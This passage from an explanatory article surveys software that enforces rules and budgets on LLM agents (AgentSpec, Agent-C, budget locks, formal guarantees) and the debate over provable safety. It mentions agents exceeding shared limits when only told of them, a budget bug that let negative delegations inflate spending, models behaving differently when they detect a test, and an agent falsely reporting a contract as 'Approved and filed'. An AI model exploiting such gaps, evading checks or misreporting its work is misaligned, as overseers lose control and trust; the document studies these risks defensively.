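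Exclusive access can also produce deadlocks. If A has locked the code and is waiting for the database, while B has locked the database and is waiting for the code, neither can continue. A standard remedy is to make all agents lock resources in the same order, which prevents circular waiting, as a cycle-free dependency graph does for robots.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. For example, before a bank transfer, the software can check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. Hand-written rules intercepted more than 90 percent of risky programs from a coding agent. In simulated household tasks, they prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, while the share of harmless tasks completed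 fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the coding agent, they caught 87 percent of risky programs.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that uses everything an agent has done so far to check whether its next proposed tool call would break a rule. Agent-C translates the rules into formulas for a satisfiability solver. If the call would break a rule, the model has to generate another. For example, a call for order details is allowed only if the order belongs to the identified customer.

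In simulated retail and airline service, Agent-C raised the share of cases in which the agent followed the rules from 77.4 to 100 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent with GPT-5. Open-weight models followed the rules in an average of 38 percent of cases without protection, 82 percent with AgentSpec and 100 percent with Agent-C. The two commercial models also completed a slightly larger share of tasks with Agent-C, partly because Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent followed the rules.

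The 100 percent figure applies only to the rules as written. If the company also accepts a name and zip code as identification, but the rule lists only email, the software will turn away legitimate customers. A missing rule is worse, because no check will detect that it is missing.

### Two agents and one budget

Suppose agents A and B buy supplies for the same department. Each may spend $1,000 a day, and the department's daily limit is $1,500. On Monday, A spends $900 and B spends $800. Both have obeyed their own limits, but together they have spent $1,700. Their individual limits guarantee only that the total stays within $2,000. Better judgment wouldn't solve the problem if A can't see B's purchases, because A can't tell which of its own purchases would put the department over its limit.

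One fix is to split the limit, for example into $750 for each agent. The agents' separate promises then together guarantee the team's, as in a valid set of contracts, and the agents don't have to communicate. The drawback is that a split can restrict an agent more than the team's limit requires, as Wang, Ames and Egerstedt found when they split the barrier condition between robots. If A needs $900 and B needs only $100, A has to stop at $750, even though the team would have been $500 under its limit.

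Locking the account avoids this waste. Each agent must reserve money before it buys, and the server handles one reservation at a time, rejecting any that would push money spent plus money reserved above $1,500. Without the lock, the agents can overspend even if both check the balance first. Suppose the team has spent $1,300 and agents A and B each want to spend $150. If both check before either pays, each sees $200 left, and the total reaches $1,600. With the lock, if A reserves first, only $50 is left, so the server rejects B's reservation. If A then crashes, its reservation ties up $150 until someone releases it. Releasing it is safe only once A's payment can no longer go through.

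*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets. It also gives an example that shows how the two repairs differ. Three agents each have to reserve 31 units before they can call a language model. If they split a budget of 60 evenly, each gets 20 and none can start. With a budget of 100, each gets 33, and all three finish after using 69 in total. A lock on the 60 units would let one agent start immediately. If it finished after using 23 units, the average in the 100-unit test, a second could then start.

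Telling agents about a limit is much less reliable than enforcing it. Heng gave teams of three a shared limit of 20 command runs. Teams that were only told the limit exceeded it in all five trials, and teams that could also see the current count exceeded it in four of five. No team exceeded the limit when the software refused the 21st run. That guarantee comes from how the software works, since five trials would be weak evidence on their own. The trials are more useful for showing whether agents still get their work done under enforcement, and average progress did not fall.

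The enforcing software can also have faults. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system in which an agent that delegates work gives the other agent part of its budget, and the system subtracts that amount from the delegating agent's budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $1,500 that handed over −$500 would have ended up with $2,000.

A hard limit can also stop an agent halfway through a job. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that this wastes the tokens (units of text that providers charge for) the agent has already used. An agent can avoid this by reserving enough tokens for the whole job before it starts, much as the braking-based barrier function keeps enough room for a robot to stop.

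### The dispute over wider guarantees

Some researchers want guarantees about much more than budgets and permissions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes that an AI system should come with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a certainty. When the paper appeared, Dalrymple was already leading a £59 million program on this approach at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its goals include a "gatekeeper" that, much like a safety filter, lets an AI system act only within proven limits.

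Supporters argue that tests can't cover everything a very capable system might do, especially if it behaves differently when it detects a test. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro add that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. People could therefore let an AI system they don't trust write the proof and rely only on the small program that checks it.

The recent results closest to this program concern software environments. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) gives a formal example of two agents that share a budget, with a proof that treats the agents as black boxes. The first agent has already spent 2 units and needs a supervisor's signature to spend any more. The second can act without a signature, and may spend 6 more units but not 9. Like Agent-C's guarantee, the result holds whatever the language models do, because it concerns only actions that pass through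 the checking software.

Critics doubt that such proofs can extend to the physical and social world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that they will cover at most rough approximations of the world over short periods, because nobody can model it in enough detail or measure its present state accurately enough. Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact if its errors stay within the stated margin. The corridor guarantee, for example, needs only the weakest braking and the longest delay, not a full description of the brakes. This reply is convincing where engineers can measure such limits. But nobody knows the limits of a persuasive message's effect on a million readers, and a filter that assumed the worst would have to block almost every message.

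A specification for deception can also be hard to write. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a negotiator that withholds its lowest price is serving its client, while a compliance agent that withholds evidence of a breach is doing wrong. They note that no score can distinguish the two cases without a specification of what should have happened. In another scenario, two agents negotiated a settlement that passed all ten checks on its outcome, although one agent had disclosed confidential information while negotiating.

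Some forms of deception are easier to define. One agent in the same study reported that a contract was "Approved and filed", but its lead agent found no approval record. Software could catch this by comparing the report with the log. That check would miss a true statement chosen to mislead, because whether a statement misleads depends on what the listener will come to believe.

Another answer from supporters is to guard the machines needed to cause the worst harms. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that runs only when it receives a proof that its rules are satisfied. A DNA synthesizer, for example, could reject dangerous sequences, so nobody would need to model everyone who might misuse it. This makes the problem much smaller, but someone still has to define a dangerous sequence, and biologists can't yet reliably predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do.
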